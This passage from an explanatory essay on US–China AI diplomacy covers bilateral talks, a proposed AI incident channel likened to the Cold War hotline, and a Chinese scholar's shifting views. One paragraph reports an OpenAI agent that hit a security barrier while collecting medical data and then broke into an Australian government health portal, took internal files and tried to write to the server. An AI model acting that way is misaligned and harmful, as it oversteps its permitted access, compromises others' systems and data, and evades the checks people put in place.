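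Much therefore depends on whether a lead lasts. DeepSeek's rapid progress suggests that a follower can catch up, which makes L smaller. If AI systems begin to improve their successors quickly, a small lead could grow and L would rise. Nobody has settled this question, and disagreements about the race often start with it.

On 19 September 2026 CNN reported that an American intelligence analyst's chatbot had wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. Forces were preparing to board the ship when an officer re-examined the intelligence and discovered that it had been produced partly with AI. The incident shows how a false output can lead to a military crisis if people act before checking it. CCTV, China's state broadcaster, presented it as a warning about America's rush into military AI. CCTV has an interest in saying so, and the mistake does not prove that competition with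 China caused the rush.

### The government talks

The two governments began to discuss these risks before the rivalry eased. After Xi Jinping and Joe Biden met near San Francisco in November 2023, they agreed to hold official talks on AI. The first session took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024 and covered the risks of AI and its global governance, according to CCTV. In Lima that November, the two leaders affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and that their countries should develop military AI prudently.

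Shen's only known title on the subject from 2024 is an article with Gao Yu, which the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies (SIIS) published in its journal the day after the Geneva meeting. The article is about AI safety governance and strategic stability amid great-power competition, according to the journal's contents list (SIIS, 2024). "Strategic stability" usually means a situation in which nuclear powers have little reason to strike first.

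Xiao Qian noted in September 2026 that the two governments had held no formal AI dialogue since Geneva. Trump and Xi had agreed to start one when Trump visited Beijing that May, and Xiao argued that the governments could use it to manage shared dangers and build technical confidence without ending their competition.

The two sides described the purpose of the talks differently. The newsletter AI Safety in China quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that they would aim to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors". China's ambassador, Xie Feng, wanted a "race to the top" on safety and proposed that the two countries "check brakes before setting off". Both positions address real risks, but Bessent's also affects open-weight models, China's strongest area. Strict rules against proliferation could hurt Chinese developers of these models more than American companies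 that keep their weights private.

Xi pressed for China to take a leading role in global AI standards at the Shanghai AI conference in July 2026, and criticised the overextension of national security, DW reported. An agreement on AI can make both China and the US safer while still favouring the country that had more say in its terms.

The Washington summit of September 2026 produced a more practical arrangement. CCTV reported that the governments had agreed to a channel for communicating about AI incidents and scheduled their next dialogue for November, though the announcement does not establish that the dialogue took place. Kevin Rudd, the global president of the Asia Society, told CCTV that he understood the channel was already operating.

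CCTV compared the channel to the Moscow–Washington hotline, a secure telegraph link that entered service in August 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, had also discussed something like a "red telephone". Su Ruolin and Jia Kai, scholars at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, had warned in 2025 that such comparisons obscure differences between AI and nuclear technology and leave out everyone except the two great powers. Shen made a related complaint in 2023, calling the Cold War one of three outdated analogies that Washington used for its relationship with China.

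Their caution applies to the new channel because a government may not be the first to learn of an AI incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent collecting Australian medical data met a security barrier, found its own way into a government health portal, obtained internal files and tried to write to the server. The company apologised publicly on 28 September. A channel between Washington and Beijing could help with such an incident only if the company told its government promptly.

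Shen's later statements do not clearly revise his 2023 position. In a CGTN video interview on 1 February 2025, he discussed DeepSeek's competitiveness and the political response to it. The headline, *Expert: DeepSeek breaks technological hegemony* (2025), is close to his earlier criticism of American dominance, but the wording is CGTN's. That November, in his interview with BreakThrough News, he returned to the digital divide, the danger he had linked to ChatGPT. His July 2026 article fits his earlier view of shared risks, but it appeared two months before the Washington summit, so it cannot show what he thinks of the incident channel.
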